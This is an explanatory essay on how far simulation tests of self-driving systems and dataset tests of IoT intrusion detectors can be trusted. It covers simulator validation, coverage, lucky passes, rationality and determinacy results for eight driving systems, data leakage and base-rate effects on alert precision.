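Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco developed a search that runs every candidate scenario in two simulators and favours those that fail in both. On average, 70% of the failures it found were valid, meaning that they did not depend on one simulator. The share was 47% for a search in a single simulator and 65% for two separate searches with merged results.

A failure that appears in several simulators is a better candidate for an expensive test with a real car, but "valid" here means only that the simulators produced the same result, and they may all have the same flaw. The small car's modular system, for example, would probably never have failed in two simulators with perfectly clean depth data. The filter can also discard real failures. If only one simulator models tyre slip, a skid will appear only in that simulator and be filtered out.

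Sorokin and colleagues combined a simplified simulator with a detailed one to save time. A classifier predicts whether the two will agree on a scenario, and the detailed simulator runs only if they might disagree. In the same testing time, this method found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. However, the simplified simulator missed some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in it, 20% failed in the detailed simulator. They also used the detailed simulator as the ground truth, so these figures don't measure how often the failures would occur on a road.

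### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Better images can help considerably. For the street in Munich, Jannussi and colleagues used *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs, so that software can draw the scene from new positions. A common measure of the statistical difference between generated and real images fell from 246 with CARLA's graphics to 38.

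Although the verdicts agreed, the car drove differently in simulation and on the road. In the rebuilt scene, the simulated car was outside its driving corridor for 67.3% of the recorded positions, by an average of 49 cm. The real car never left the corridor, but it steered less smoothly. On a street with parked cars on both sides, a difference of half a metre could cause the car to scrape a mirror, so three matching passes are weak evidence that the simulator would also reproduce a near miss.

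*DecoupleGS* (2026) tested four such simulators by giving the driving network UniAD real images and then rendered copies of them. With real images, UniAD's planned path was on average 0.76 m from the recorded one. With rendered images, the error was 0.82 m for the paper's own simulator and between 0.94 and 1.15 m for the other three. All four simulators therefore overstated the network's error. This was an open-loop test, so the car never left the recorded path.

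The main difficulty arises when the car leaves that path. *FlowSim* (2026) explains that these methods fit each scene to one recorded drive and must estimate how it looks from positions the camera never visited, so the images can be blurred or missing objects. A car that swerves or drifts out of its lane moves into those positions, so the images tend to be worst in the runs that matter most. *FlowSim* simulates the network's internal representation of the scene instead of rendering images. The test therefore skips the part of the network that processes images, where the gap was so harmful in the indoor tests.

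### Worlds that a network generates

Some testers replace the simulator's graphics with a video model, or *world model*. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. The model can produce storms, unusual obstacles and pedestrians who react to the car, which a reconstruction of a single recording cannot.

The video generator's errors grow with time because it builds each new frame on frames it has already generated. In 20-second runs, NVIDIA measured a statistical distance between generated and real video of 95.5 in the first five seconds and 268.4 in the last five. With an earlier version of the training, the distance rose from 109.3 to 409.2. The drift has shrunk, but a failure in the twentieth second is still more suspect than one in the third.

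The method also adds a delay. OmniDreams generates video in blocks of 8 frames for one camera or 16 for four, and the simulated car keeps to its planned path until the next block begins. At 30 frames a second, the car could therefore react up to 0.27 s late with one camera or 0.53 s late with four. In the worked cut-in example, where the gap closes at 7 m/s, it would shrink by up to 1.9 or 3.7 m during that delay, enough to turn a narrow pass into a collision.

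NVIDIA compared driving networks in both OmniDreams and a simulator built from reconstructed scenes. If the two simulators rank the networks in the same order, that is useful to know, but it shows only that the simulators agree. Road tests would be needed to confirm the order.

### What validating a simulator requires

To validate a simulator, testers need real runs that match the simulated ones in scenario, software and starting conditions. These are hard to obtain because, as *DriveE2E* points out, nobody can make the same road users repeat the same movements at a real junction, and controlling the traffic artificially could endanger others. Testers can stage scenarios on a track, or record a real event and rebuild it. Either way, they need repeated runs. The small car's modular system failed half of its real runs in the hard scenario, so a single run could not have shown whether the simulator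 was right.

The testers should also set a tolerance before they see the results, because choosing it afterwards can let them approve or reject the same simulator. On the Munich street, the simulator with reconstructed images would have met a rule that the pass or fail verdicts must agree, but not a rule that the car may leave the corridor by no more than 20 cm on average.

The right tolerance for simulator error depends on how close the tested scenarios come to failure. In the worked cut-in example, the car has almost 9 m to spare in clear air but only about 20 cm in fog at 24.5 m/s. If the simulated gap is accurate to within half a metre, the simulator can establish whether the car would collide in clear air, but not in fog. Waymo requires its simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, which is a one-sided tolerance. This guards against a simulator that produces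 too few collisions, but a simulator could meet the requirement with collisions in the wrong scenarios.

Finally, a validated simulator needs a stated range of validity. The small car's digital twin turned fairly accurately to the right but badly to the left, so testing only right turns would have made it look better than it was. The range can also differ between measures. In the stunt tests, the shape of the path carried over directly, but turning rates carried over only after researchers adjusted them for speed. For a reconstructed scene, the range would include how far the car can move from the recorded path, and for a world model, how long the simulation can run. The UN rules on credible simulation leave manufacturers to justify such limits themselves.

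### Conclusions that survive an imperfect simulator

Simulation needs the least accuracy when it is used to find candidate faults. If engineers check each simulated failure on a track or in mixed reality, a false one wastes their time but does not lead to a false claim of safety. A false pass can lead to such a claim. All seven of the small car's real failures occurred in scenarios that it had passed in pure simulation.

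The indoor tests also give more reason to trust simulated faults in planning logic, such as Apollo no longer accounting for the wall at the stop sign, than simulated faults in perception. Once the small car's planner received exact obstacle positions, the simulated and real results agreed in all eight runs. The simulation still has to model the car's motion accurately enough.

A simulator can be used to rank two versions of a system if its errors affect both about equally. This is plausible for two planners that use the same perception software, if the difference between their results is larger than the simulator's error. For systems with different sensors, the ranking can easily be wrong. In the hard indoor scenario, the modular system never failed in pure simulation and the end-to-end network always did, but the network did better in reality. Even a small change to a network, such as retraining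 it on simulated images, could improve its simulated score without improving its driving.

Simulation can also make a real-world estimate more precise, even if the simulator is consistently wrong. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired events from road tests with simulations of the same events. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the car drive for eight. The method relies on a correction known as a *control variate*:

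corrected estimate = R − b × (S₁ − S₂),

where R is the average real result, S₁ the simulated average for the same events, S₂ the simulated average for many more events of the same kind, and b how much the real result changes per unit of the simulated one.

Suppose a car strays 20 cm from the lane centre on average in 200 real events. The simulator gives an average of 26 cm for those events and 24 cm for 10,000 others, so the 200 events were evidently a little harder than usual. With b = 0.8, the correction is 0.8 times this 2 cm difference, and the corrected estimate is 20 − 0.8 × 2 = 18.4 cm. If the simulator adds 6 cm to every event, this error cancels out because it is in both simulated averages.

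The gain depends on how strongly the real and simulated results correlate. If their squared correlation is 0.5, running a very large number of simulations halves the variance of the estimate, as doubling the number of road events would. The additional simulated events must come from the same mix of traffic as the real ones. *Sim2Val* found a high correlation for measures such as lane position and distance to other vehicles. Collisions are harder to estimate, because if no real run ends in one, testers can't check the simulated collisions against real ones.

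## Does passing the tested scenarios say anything about the untested ones?

Even a simulator that matched the road exactly would run only the scenarios testers gave it. Suppose they describe a cut-in with eight parameters: the two speeds, the gap, the duration of the lane change, visibility, the angle of the sun, and the grip and curvature of the road. With ten levels for each, there are 100 million concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds a run, one simulator would need about 95 years to run them all.

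Including every pair of values takes far fewer runs. Any two parameters have 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of levels, and each run contains only one of them, so the minimum is 100 runs. A simple recipe needs 121. Give each run two numbers, *i* and *j*, from 0 to 10, number the parameters *k* from 0 to 7, and set parameter *k* to level

(i + k × j) mod 11,

where "mod 11" means the remainder after division by 11. Any two parameters then go through all their combinations exactly once. (This works because 11 is a prime number. The tester has only ten levels, so she replaces the eleventh with any of the others.) The 121 runs are about one in 830,000 of the total.

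### What coverage assumes about faults

Testers call such a set of runs a *covering array*. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), its main limit is that a fault may depend on more parameters than the array combines. If a car fails only at one combination of visibility, gap and speed, an array for pairs may not include it. Three parameters have 1,000 combinations of levels, and 121 runs can contain at most 121 of them. Covering every group of three takes at least 1,000 runs, and covering all eight parameters together takes 100 million. Testers therefore usually combine covering arrays with random sampling.

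Driving faults often fill a whole region of values, so they are easier to hit. In the worked cut-in example, about 8% of evenly spread cases end in a collision, so 121 varied runs would probably include several. But a region can still fit between two tested levels. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) had Apollo pull out from a standstill onto a main road. When the approaching car started 85 m away, Apollo waited for it. At 95 m, Apollo merged safely ahead of it. At 90 m, with the road beyond the merge clear for at least 90 m, Apollo pulled out just as the other car arrived and hit its side. The researchers began with steps of 40 m, so their first grid had values at 80 m and 120 m. Testing every value on that grid missed the crash, which they found only by adding finer steps wherever Apollo's decision changed.

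Evidence that higher coverage helps testers find more faults is mostly indirect. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tested an earlier version of Apollo by generating scenarios so that each new one covered as many untested combinations as possible. Apollo could not make some simple right turns, accelerated uncomfortably and sometimes drove dangerously. Almost any varied set of tests would reveal trouble with simple right turns, though, so the result does not show that higher coverage helped. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) repeats an earlier study's claim that covering arrays need far fewer tests and still find the faults. A fair check would compare a covering array with an equal number of random runs on a system whose faults are already known.

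### Coverage of what?

Calculating a coverage percentage also requires a complete list of what should be covered. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain, but nobody has that list. An engineer interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) said that companies don't know every critical scenario even for simple driving functions, and may add one only after it has happened. A figure such as 95% is therefore a share of the tester's own list, and may be a poor guide to how much of what happens on the road has been covered.

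With generated worlds, testers can't even assume that they ran the scenario they requested. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night that produces a daytime scene with only vehicles. It counts the conditions requested, the conditions that occurred, and the conditions with at least one usable run, meaning a plausible run that is neither a duplicate nor a product of the generator's errors. If a tester requests 20 conditions, 16 occur and 12 have a usable run, coverage is 12 out of 20, or 60%. In the main experiment with a video-based simulator, 304 of 360 requests produced all the evidence needed, and the other 56 produced only part of it.

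Cui and colleagues also propose that testing can end when recent runs add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, no required condition is missing, the generator makes few errors, and the uncertainty about the failure rate is small enough. Coverage can stop growing just because the generator keeps producing similar scenes, so the estimate of the failure rate is more useful than coverage. That estimate also applies to untested runs, but only those from the same generator with the same mix of requests.

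### Passing by luck

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many passes are not evidence of good driving, though all these measures treat them as if they were.

In their main example, the tested car joins a main road on which another car is approaching. The two cars conflict if both are within *d* metres of the merge point at the same time. Suppose the tested car ignores the other one and keeps a constant speed. If the cars start at distances xₑ and xₐ from the merge point, with speeds vₑ and vₐ, they can conflict only if

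|xₑ/vₑ − xₐ/vₐ| ≤ d/vₑ + d/vₐ.

The left side is the difference between their arrival times, and the right side is the sum of the times they each need to cover *d* metres. At equal speeds, the condition becomes |xₑ − xₐ| ≤ 2d. With *d* at 5 m, the careless car is safe whenever the two starting distances differ by more than 10 m. If a tester draws both distances at random between 0 and 100 m, the car passes 81% of the time.

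This is a false acceptance, and a rule that forbids only collisions can't detect it. To avoid it, Li and colleagues want every test to put the car in a situation where it will fail unless it changes its speed. They criticise safety records based on distance for the same reason. A car can follow another along a motorway for hours without meeting a conflict, so they would rather know how many conflicts it met and how it handled them.

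### Failing without a chance

False rejection is the opposite error. Many search methods create dangerous situations by controlling the surrounding cars, some of which run stop signs or cut in too late for anyone to brake. Li and colleagues collected studies of who caused the resulting accidents.

| Source of the scenarios | Accidents | Caused by other vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars at constant speed from random starting points | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
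| AV-Fuzzer, a search method | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz, a search method | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 25 (24%) |

Repetition can also distort the count. Another method, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents, but only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that should not have affected the tested car.

Fault is an imperfect guide to which failures count, because a good driver can often avoid an accident that somebody else starts, as Waymo's software did in most of its simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. A tester who discarded every accident caused by another car would miss those the tested car could have avoided. It is better to check whether the tested car had any safe response, which Li and colleagues have a way to calculate for simple conflicts.

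### The hardest fair test

They consider a car that must give way at a merge or an intersection. Another car approaches on the main road, and a third is ahead on the tested car's route, past the point where the two routes meet. One test is harder than another if it leaves the tested car fewer safe responses, all of which would also be safe in the easier test. For given starting distances, the test is hardest when the approaching car drives at the speed limit and the car ahead is standing still.

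The tested car can either wait or go first. Which of these is safe depends on three properties of the car:

- B(v), the distance it needs to stop from speed *v*
- T(x, v), the time it needs to cover distance *x* while accelerating from speed *v*
- V(x, v), its speed at the end of that distance

It can wait safely if B(vₑ) ≤ xₑ, which means that it can still stop before the conflict point. To go first, it must reach that point before the approaching car and then be able to stop behind the stationary one. If *L* is the speed limit and x_f the stationary car's distance beyond the conflict point, this requires

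xₐ ≥ L × T(xₑ, vₑ) and x_f ≥ B(V(xₑ, vₑ)).

Suppose the tested car is 20 m from the conflict point and travelling at 10 m/s. It accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s², and the speed limit on the main road is 15 m/s.

1. Stopping takes 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m, so it can safely wait.
2. If it accelerates, it reaches the conflict point at √(10² + 2 × 2 × 20), or about 13.4 m/s.
3. This takes (13.4 − 10) / 2, or about 1.71 s.
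4. The approaching car covers about 25.6 m in that time, so it must start at least that far away.
5. Stopping from 13.4 m/s takes 180 / 10 = 18 m, so the stationary car must be at least 18 m beyond the conflict point.

At a constant 10 m/s, the tested car would reach the conflict point in 2 s, while the approaching car covers 30 m. With the stationary car at least 18 m beyond the point, there are three possibilities.

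| Approaching car starts | Safe choices | What a pass shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 25.6 m away | Wait | The car recognised that it could not go first |
| 25.6 to 30 m away | Wait, or accelerate and go first | The car waited, or judged its acceleration correctly |
| More than 30 m away | Wait, or go first at the same speed | Nothing about how it handles the conflict |

The band in which the car has to accelerate to go first is 4.4 m wide. If testers chose the starting distance at random from 0 to 320 m, the range in the 2024 study, about one run in 70 would fall within that band.

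The formula has no safety margin. With a start at exactly 25.6 m, both cars reach the conflict point at the same moment and would collide, because real cars have length. The researchers' 2024 study used a stricter formula for merges, which also leaves the approaching car enough room to brake. If that car also brakes at 5 m/s², the minimum rises by 22.5 m to about 48 m. A start at 35 m is therefore too close to go first under the 2024 formula, even though the 2025 formula makes it too easy a test to prove anything. Testers need to agree on a safety margin before they call a result a false acceptance or a false rejection.

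### Rationality: does a hard pass imply an easy one?

If a car passes the hardest fair test, it seems safe to conclude that it will pass easier ones. Li and colleagues call a driving system *rational* if passing the hardest fair test does mean it will pass the easier ones. For a rational system, the test at 25.6 m and 18 m would represent every case with more room. If both distances vary in steps of 1 m up to 320 m, there are about 89,000 such cases.

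Starting speeds can be combined in a similar way. At 8 m/s, the car in the example needs 2 s to reach the conflict point and arrives at 12 m/s, so the minimum distances are 30 m and 14.4 m. A tester can take the larger of each pair of minimums, 30 m and 18 m, and treat any starting speed between 8 and 10 m/s as safe at distances beyond these. This excludes some cases that the car could handle, but smaller steps in speed exclude fewer. If the system is rational, the share of feasible cases that the tests represent is then a real coverage figure for this situation.

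Many systems can pass one scenario and fail another that seems easier. In a 2024 study, the self-driving system Apollo changed lanes at 10 m/s while another car approached from 60 m behind the point where Apollo would enter the lane. The manoeuvre was safe when the next car ahead in that lane was 60 to 70 m beyond that point. When the car ahead was 75 m or more beyond it, Apollo had more room, but the car behind hit Apollo.

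A self-driving system can also be irrationally cautious. Apollo approached a merge at 15 m/s, with the next car 100 m beyond the merge. It went first when the approaching car was 70 to 85 m away, waited when that car was 90 to 155 m away, and went first again at 160 m.

Some systems also change their behaviour when the difficulty stays the same. LMDrive, which uses a language model, merged ahead of a car that was 35 m from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car 10 m behind that one, LMDrive waited for both. The second car should not have mattered, since LMDrive had merged ahead of the nearer one in the first test. Other systems passed a test and then failed it after the researchers rotated the whole scene without changing any distance or speed. Few testers would think to vary a scene's compass direction.

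### Determinacy: does a pass cover the moments within it?

A run of several seconds takes a car through many combinations of position and speed. If the car passes, a tester might assume it would also pass a run starting from any point in that run. Li and colleagues call a system *determinate* if that assumption holds.

Unlike a car that always brakes at the same rate, Apollo is not determinate. It needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. Once it has slowed to 15 m/s during that stop, it needs another 20.4 m. If a new run starts at 15 m/s, however, it needs 31.7 m, because its braking force builds up gradually. With an obstacle 25 m away, Apollo would stop in time in the first case but not in the second.

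In one test, the driver built into the CARLA simulator started 11.05 m from an intersection at 5 m/s, accelerated and crossed safely ahead of another car. After 2.7 m, its speed was 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 m away. When the researchers started a new run with exactly those values, the driver accelerated less and crashed.

Determinacy is different from getting the same result twice. In the 2024 study, the researchers switched off or fixed the known sources of randomness in the four modular systems, but Apollo's braking distances still depended on when braking began.

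The braking example is less worrying than it sounds, because one of the two cars at 15 m/s is already braking hard and the other has yet to start. Any car whose brakes need time to build up force will fail this test if the tester records only position and speed. Adding current acceleration to the recorded state would explain the difference, but it would also add another parameter for the tests to cover.

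### Results for eight driving systems

Li and colleagues report results for eight open driving systems in four situations. Four of the systems are modular (Apollo, Autoware and the drivers built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators), and four are end-to-end networks (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive).

In the table, a single percentage is the share of tests with a safety failure around the point where the system switches from waiting to going first. A figure after a plus sign is the share in which the system failed an easier case after passing a harder one. "Stuck" means the system never went first, however much room it had, and "unsafe" means it broke a safety rule at every distance. The fractions are counts of starting conditions.

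| System | Merge at a yield sign | Lane change | Intersection with yield signs | Intersection with traffic lights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | 0.8% | 29.4% + 3.9% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | Stuck | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| CARLA's driver | 9.0% | 17.5%, stuck in 2 of 4 | 47.5% | Stuck in 2 of 4 |
| LGSVL's driver | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | Unsafe |
| InterFuser | 5.1% + 1.7% | 12.5% + 3.8% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
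| MILE | 9.5% | Stuck | 60.3% | 16.0% + 7.3% |
| Transfuser | 6.8% + 4.2% | Stuck | 71.5% | Stuck |
| LMDrive | 2.5% + 4.9% | Stuck | Wrong route or unsafe | Wrong route or unsafe |

Apollo was also irrationally cautious in 12.7% of merge tests. For LMDrive at intersections, the paper's text and table differ on which failures occurred. Five of the eight systems, Apollo and all four end-to-end networks, were irrational in at least one situation. None of the eight was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL's driver was determinate when braking.

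The most striking failure rates are for intersections with yield signs, where seven systems had safety failures in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests. If the scoring was the same as in the 2024 study, most of these failures may not have been crashes. That study's rules forbade two cars from being in a 24 m zone around the intersection at the same time, and forbade the tested car from stopping there. Apollo's failures from a standing start were of these two kinds, but they occurred over a wide range of distances. With the next car 80 m beyond the intersection, Apollo broke the rules whenever the approaching car started between 120 and 245 m away.

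The percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving either. In the 2024 study, the researchers placed extra tests around the distances where each system's decision changed, which is where failures were most likely. The simulator gave Apollo, Autoware and CARLA's driver the positions of other vehicles directly, so these tests exclude perception failures. End-to-end networks have to work from sensor data, so it is unfair to compare the two groups by their percentages alone.

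### Are strong guarantees out of reach?

Li and colleagues conclude that strong safety guarantees are impossible unless developers design driving systems to be rational and determinate. They consider this achievable for modular systems but can hardly imagine it for end-to-end networks. The guarantee they have in mind is about one failure in 100 million hours. If each failure means a death and cars average 25 miles per hour, that is roughly 27 times safer than American drivers in RAND's figures. Demonstrating that rate would take 300 million failure-free hours by the 3/n rule. Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours at the same speed.

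Statisticians can answer that estimating a failure rate doesn't require a system to be rational or determinate. The 3/n rule holds for any system tested on a random sample of the merges that cars will meet. If a system crashes at 90 m but not at 85 or 95 m, that failure counts toward the rate in proportion to how often such merges occur. Lucky passes also matter less in a large sample. The careless car that passes 81% of random merges has a 1.5% chance of passing 20 in a row.

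This answer is correct, but it needs a representative sample, which is hard to get, and many runs if the target is strict. It also gives only an average, so a system that fails in 0.1% of all merges might fail in every merge at one badly designed junction. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, accept that overall risk should be estimated with representative benchmarks and statistics, and recommend also analyzing critical situations case by case. Weighting dangerous scenarios by their frequency in traffic reduces the number of runs needed and also doesn't require rationality.

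Another objection is that open research systems may not represent the cars on the road. Two of the eight systems are simulators' own built-in drivers, and the study tested one version of each modular system. Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, which would be surprising if their software were unsafe in half of all conflicts at yield signs. But a low crash rate doesn't show that Waymo's software is rational, because irrational failures could be rare or cause no injuries, and outsiders can't run the test on it. The results therefore show that testers can't assume rationality, but not how common irrationality is in commercial systems.

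The method also relies on breaking traffic down into conflicts with one approaching car and one car ahead. Li and colleagues argue that a system that handles these safely will handle more complicated traffic, but their own results call this assumption into question. LMDrive changed its decision when a second car approached, so testing it with one approaching car does not show what it will do with two.

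Rationality may still be useful as a tendency that testers measure. In the eight-system study, failures in easier cases after a harder pass made up at most 7.3% of the tests in any situation. A pass in the hardest test therefore makes passes in the easier ones more likely, but it is far from enough to support a claim of one failure in a million. To check a particular system, a tester can follow the hardest pass with a random sample of easier cases. If the system fails in 5% of them, 59 runs have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. If all 59 pass, she can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in less than 5% of the easier cases, without relying on the ordering of cases by difficulty.

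## Internet of Things: do detectors tested on recorded data work on live networks?

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) explains that real attack data is hard to collect, so researchers who study intrusion detection often generate their own. For connected devices, they usually build a small network of cameras, plugs and sensors, run scripted attacks on it and record the packets, the small units in which networks send data. Software condenses the packets into *flow records*, which summarise an exchange between two devices by features such as its duration, number of packets and average packet size. The researchers label each record as normal or malicious, train a model on some of the records and test it on the rest, which is an open-loop test.

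### Inside a testbed

*CICIoT2023* (Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used dataset from a Canadian laboratory with 105 devices, mostly smart-home products such as speakers, cameras and lamps. Small computers called Raspberry Pis attacked the other devices in 33 ways, including floods of traffic, network scans, password guessing and variants of Mirai, a program that joins infected devices into a *botnet* that an attacker controls remotely. The recordings fill 548 GB. The normal traffic comes from 16 hours without attacks.

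Other datasets are narrower or have a different focus. For N-BaIoT, researchers attacked nine commercial devices with two botnets. Edge-IIoTset includes industrial devices and 14 categories of attack. *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* describes CICIoT2023 as the most realistic general benchmark, because of its physical devices and range of attacks.

Neto and colleagues shuffled the records, trained five kinds of model on 80% of them and tested the models on the rest. All five distinguished attacks from normal traffic with over 98% accuracy. However, *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) counts only 1.1 million normal records among the dataset's 46.8 million, so a detector that called everything an attack would be 97.7% accurate. Web-based and password-guessing attacks are so rare in the dataset that a detector could miss all of them and lose less than 0.1 percentage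 points of accuracy.

The team averaged normal traffic over windows of 10 packets and floods over windows of 100, which may also have made the task easier. Suppose one feature is the share of packets that carry a certain flag. In a window of 10 packets, this share is always a multiple of 0.1, so a value of 0.37 can only come from a window of 100 packets, which means a flood. A detector on a live network would have to use a window size chosen before it could determine whether an attack was under way.

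### Obvious attacks, shared sessions and giveaway features

Some recorded attacks are so conspicuous that a detector hardly needs machine learning. Arp and colleagues re-examined a two-hour recording of Mirai spreading through a network of nine connected devices and three PCs. The attack begins after 74 minutes, and normal activity seems to stop then. The researchers counted the packets in each 10-second window and flagged unusual counts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this method caught 99.6% of the malicious packets, while Kitsune, a deep-learning detector, caught 88.2%. On a real network, Mirai would probably be a tiny part of the traffic, and the researchers don't claim that counting packets would catch it there. But a test on this recording cannot show that Kitsune's extra complexity is worthwhile.

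Arp and colleagues also reviewed 30 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in each. In 90% of the papers, the data was at least partly unrepresentative. In 73%, the model had access to at least some information it would not have in practice.

Random splits are a common source of such *data leakage*, in which training and test data share information. A flood produces many nearly identical flows. If researchers shuffle them and split them between training and test data, the model has already seen close copies of the test cases. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) therefore trains on the earlier part of each CICIoT2023 recording and tests on the later part. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, conclude that another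 dataset, Edge-IIoTset, is saturated with duplicate records.

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) measures the effect of leakage using 3.6 million flows from 126 recordings and some separate normal traffic. In one test, a model detected 93.7% of malicious flows after a random split, but 79.7% when the researchers kept each recording entirely in either the training or the test data. The random split also produced more false alarms. As a result, in three of four comparisons, the overall score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms, was about the same as or lower than when recordings were kept whole.

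The same dataset has features that could let a model identify attacks without learning what they look like. One is the machine's address, since one machine sent 99.5% of the malicious flows in six of the seven attack categories, but removing addresses lowered the model's overall score by only 0.3 points. Timestamps distorted the test far more, because the dataset's creators had recorded each kind of attack in its own period. Removing them cut the model's detection of ARP spoofing, in which one device impersonates another to intercept its traffic, from 99.5% to 36%.

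A detector can also score well overall while missing every instance of a particular attack. In Roy and Minu's tests using only the behaviour of the traffic, three of the four models detected over 99.8% of flows from denial-of-service attacks, but none detected any DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through ordinary-looking address lookups. The recordings contained only 1,611 beaconing flows among more than a million normal ones.

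A high score on shuffled recordings therefore shows that a model can separate these attacks from this normal traffic. To be workable, the model must also succeed on traffic that differs from the training data in the ways a customer's traffic would.

### Later traffic, new attacks and other networks

*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) recommends testing detectors separately on new time periods, devices, attack sessions and datasets where possible, and also on a live gateway. A test on a new device, for example, would show whether a detector trained on one brand's cameras raises false alarms about another's.

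Several studies compare ordinary tests with stricter ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a general network dataset, and tests models on later traffic and on attack types absent from their training data. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) combines several botnet datasets and holds back one at a time. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trains models on one dataset and tests them on another. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) trains four small models on Edge-IIoTset and tests them on two other networks.

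Several rows of the table use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alerts that correspond to real attacks. F1 is high only if both shares are high.

| Change from training to test | Study | Measure | Ordinary test | Stricter test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later traffic | *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, neural network | Known attacks detected | 99.9% | 96.2% |
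| Later traffic | *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* | F1 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| New type of attack | *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, neural network | Attacks detected | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| New dataset | *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* | F1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| New dataset | *Assessing Generalisation Capability*, random forest | Accuracy | 95.1% and 99.8% | Below 40% |
| New network (Gotham) | Hakim and colleagues | F1 | 0.97 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
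| New network (WUSTL-IIoT-2021) | Hakim and colleagues | F1 | 0.97 | 0.09 to 0.13 |

Detectors perform only slightly worse on later traffic, probably because it comes from the same devices and attack tools. Splitting the data by time also doesn't rule out leakage. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) points out that a window of consecutive records can include records from both sides of the split, and that researchers sometimes use the test data to set the alarm threshold.

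The results on other networks are much worse than they first appear in the table. In WUSTL-IIoT-2021, 7.3% of the traffic was malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.14. None of the four models reached that. On Gotham, flagging everything would score about 0.19, and only two models clearly did better. Gotham's devices are emulated in software, according to *Emulation-Based Dataset EmuIoT-VT for NIDS in IoT Systems*, so it is not a live network either.

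Hakim and colleagues traced much of the failure to port numbers, which indicate the program or service at each end of a connection. They had replaced the exact numbers with four broad categories to stop the models from memorising them, but the models came to depend on the categories. For one model, the most influential sign of an attack was a missing destination port. The port was missing in 40.5% of the malicious traffic in Edge-IIoTset, but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

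The test was hard because the models could use only 16 features that the researchers had defined for all three datasets. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 lacked four of these, which the researchers filled with zeros. The results therefore show only that these models did not work on the two new networks, and a detector with richer data might do better.

The software that creates flow records can change a detector's input. In *Revisiting Network Traffic Analysis*, Vitorino, Pinto and colleagues (2025) reprocessed the original packets of the Bot-IoT dataset with their own tool and different settings. Their version contains about 1.6 million normal flows, compared with 7,441 in the published version. A customer who creates flow records with different software from the developer's could therefore give the detector unfamiliar records even if the network traffic were identical.

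### A million flows and a hundred attacks

Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious flows and raises false alarms on 1% of normal ones. It produces 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes a minute to check, checking them all takes about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

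The share of alerts that are real, also called *precision*, is

d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a)),

where *a* is the share of traffic that is malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The next table applies the formula to the same detector with different mixtures of traffic. The balanced mixture matches the test data in *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks*, which has 33,000 malicious and 33,000 normal flows.

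| Traffic | Malicious share | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of CICIoT2023 | 97.7% | 99.98% |
| Balanced test data | 50% | 99% |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 7.3% | 89% |
| The network in the example | 0.01% | 1% |

For half the alerts in the last row to be real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01% without losing any detections.

Hakim and colleagues' results also show this effect. One of their models detected about 98% of the attacks in both tests on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, but its F1 was 0.53 in the first and 0.13 in the second. They call the sample in the first test balanced, but their accuracy and precision figures imply that about 37% of its traffic was malicious. They also conclude that balancing the data changes which network looks harder, which is doubtful because, by the same calculation, only about 10% of the traffic in the "balanced"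 Gotham sample was malicious.

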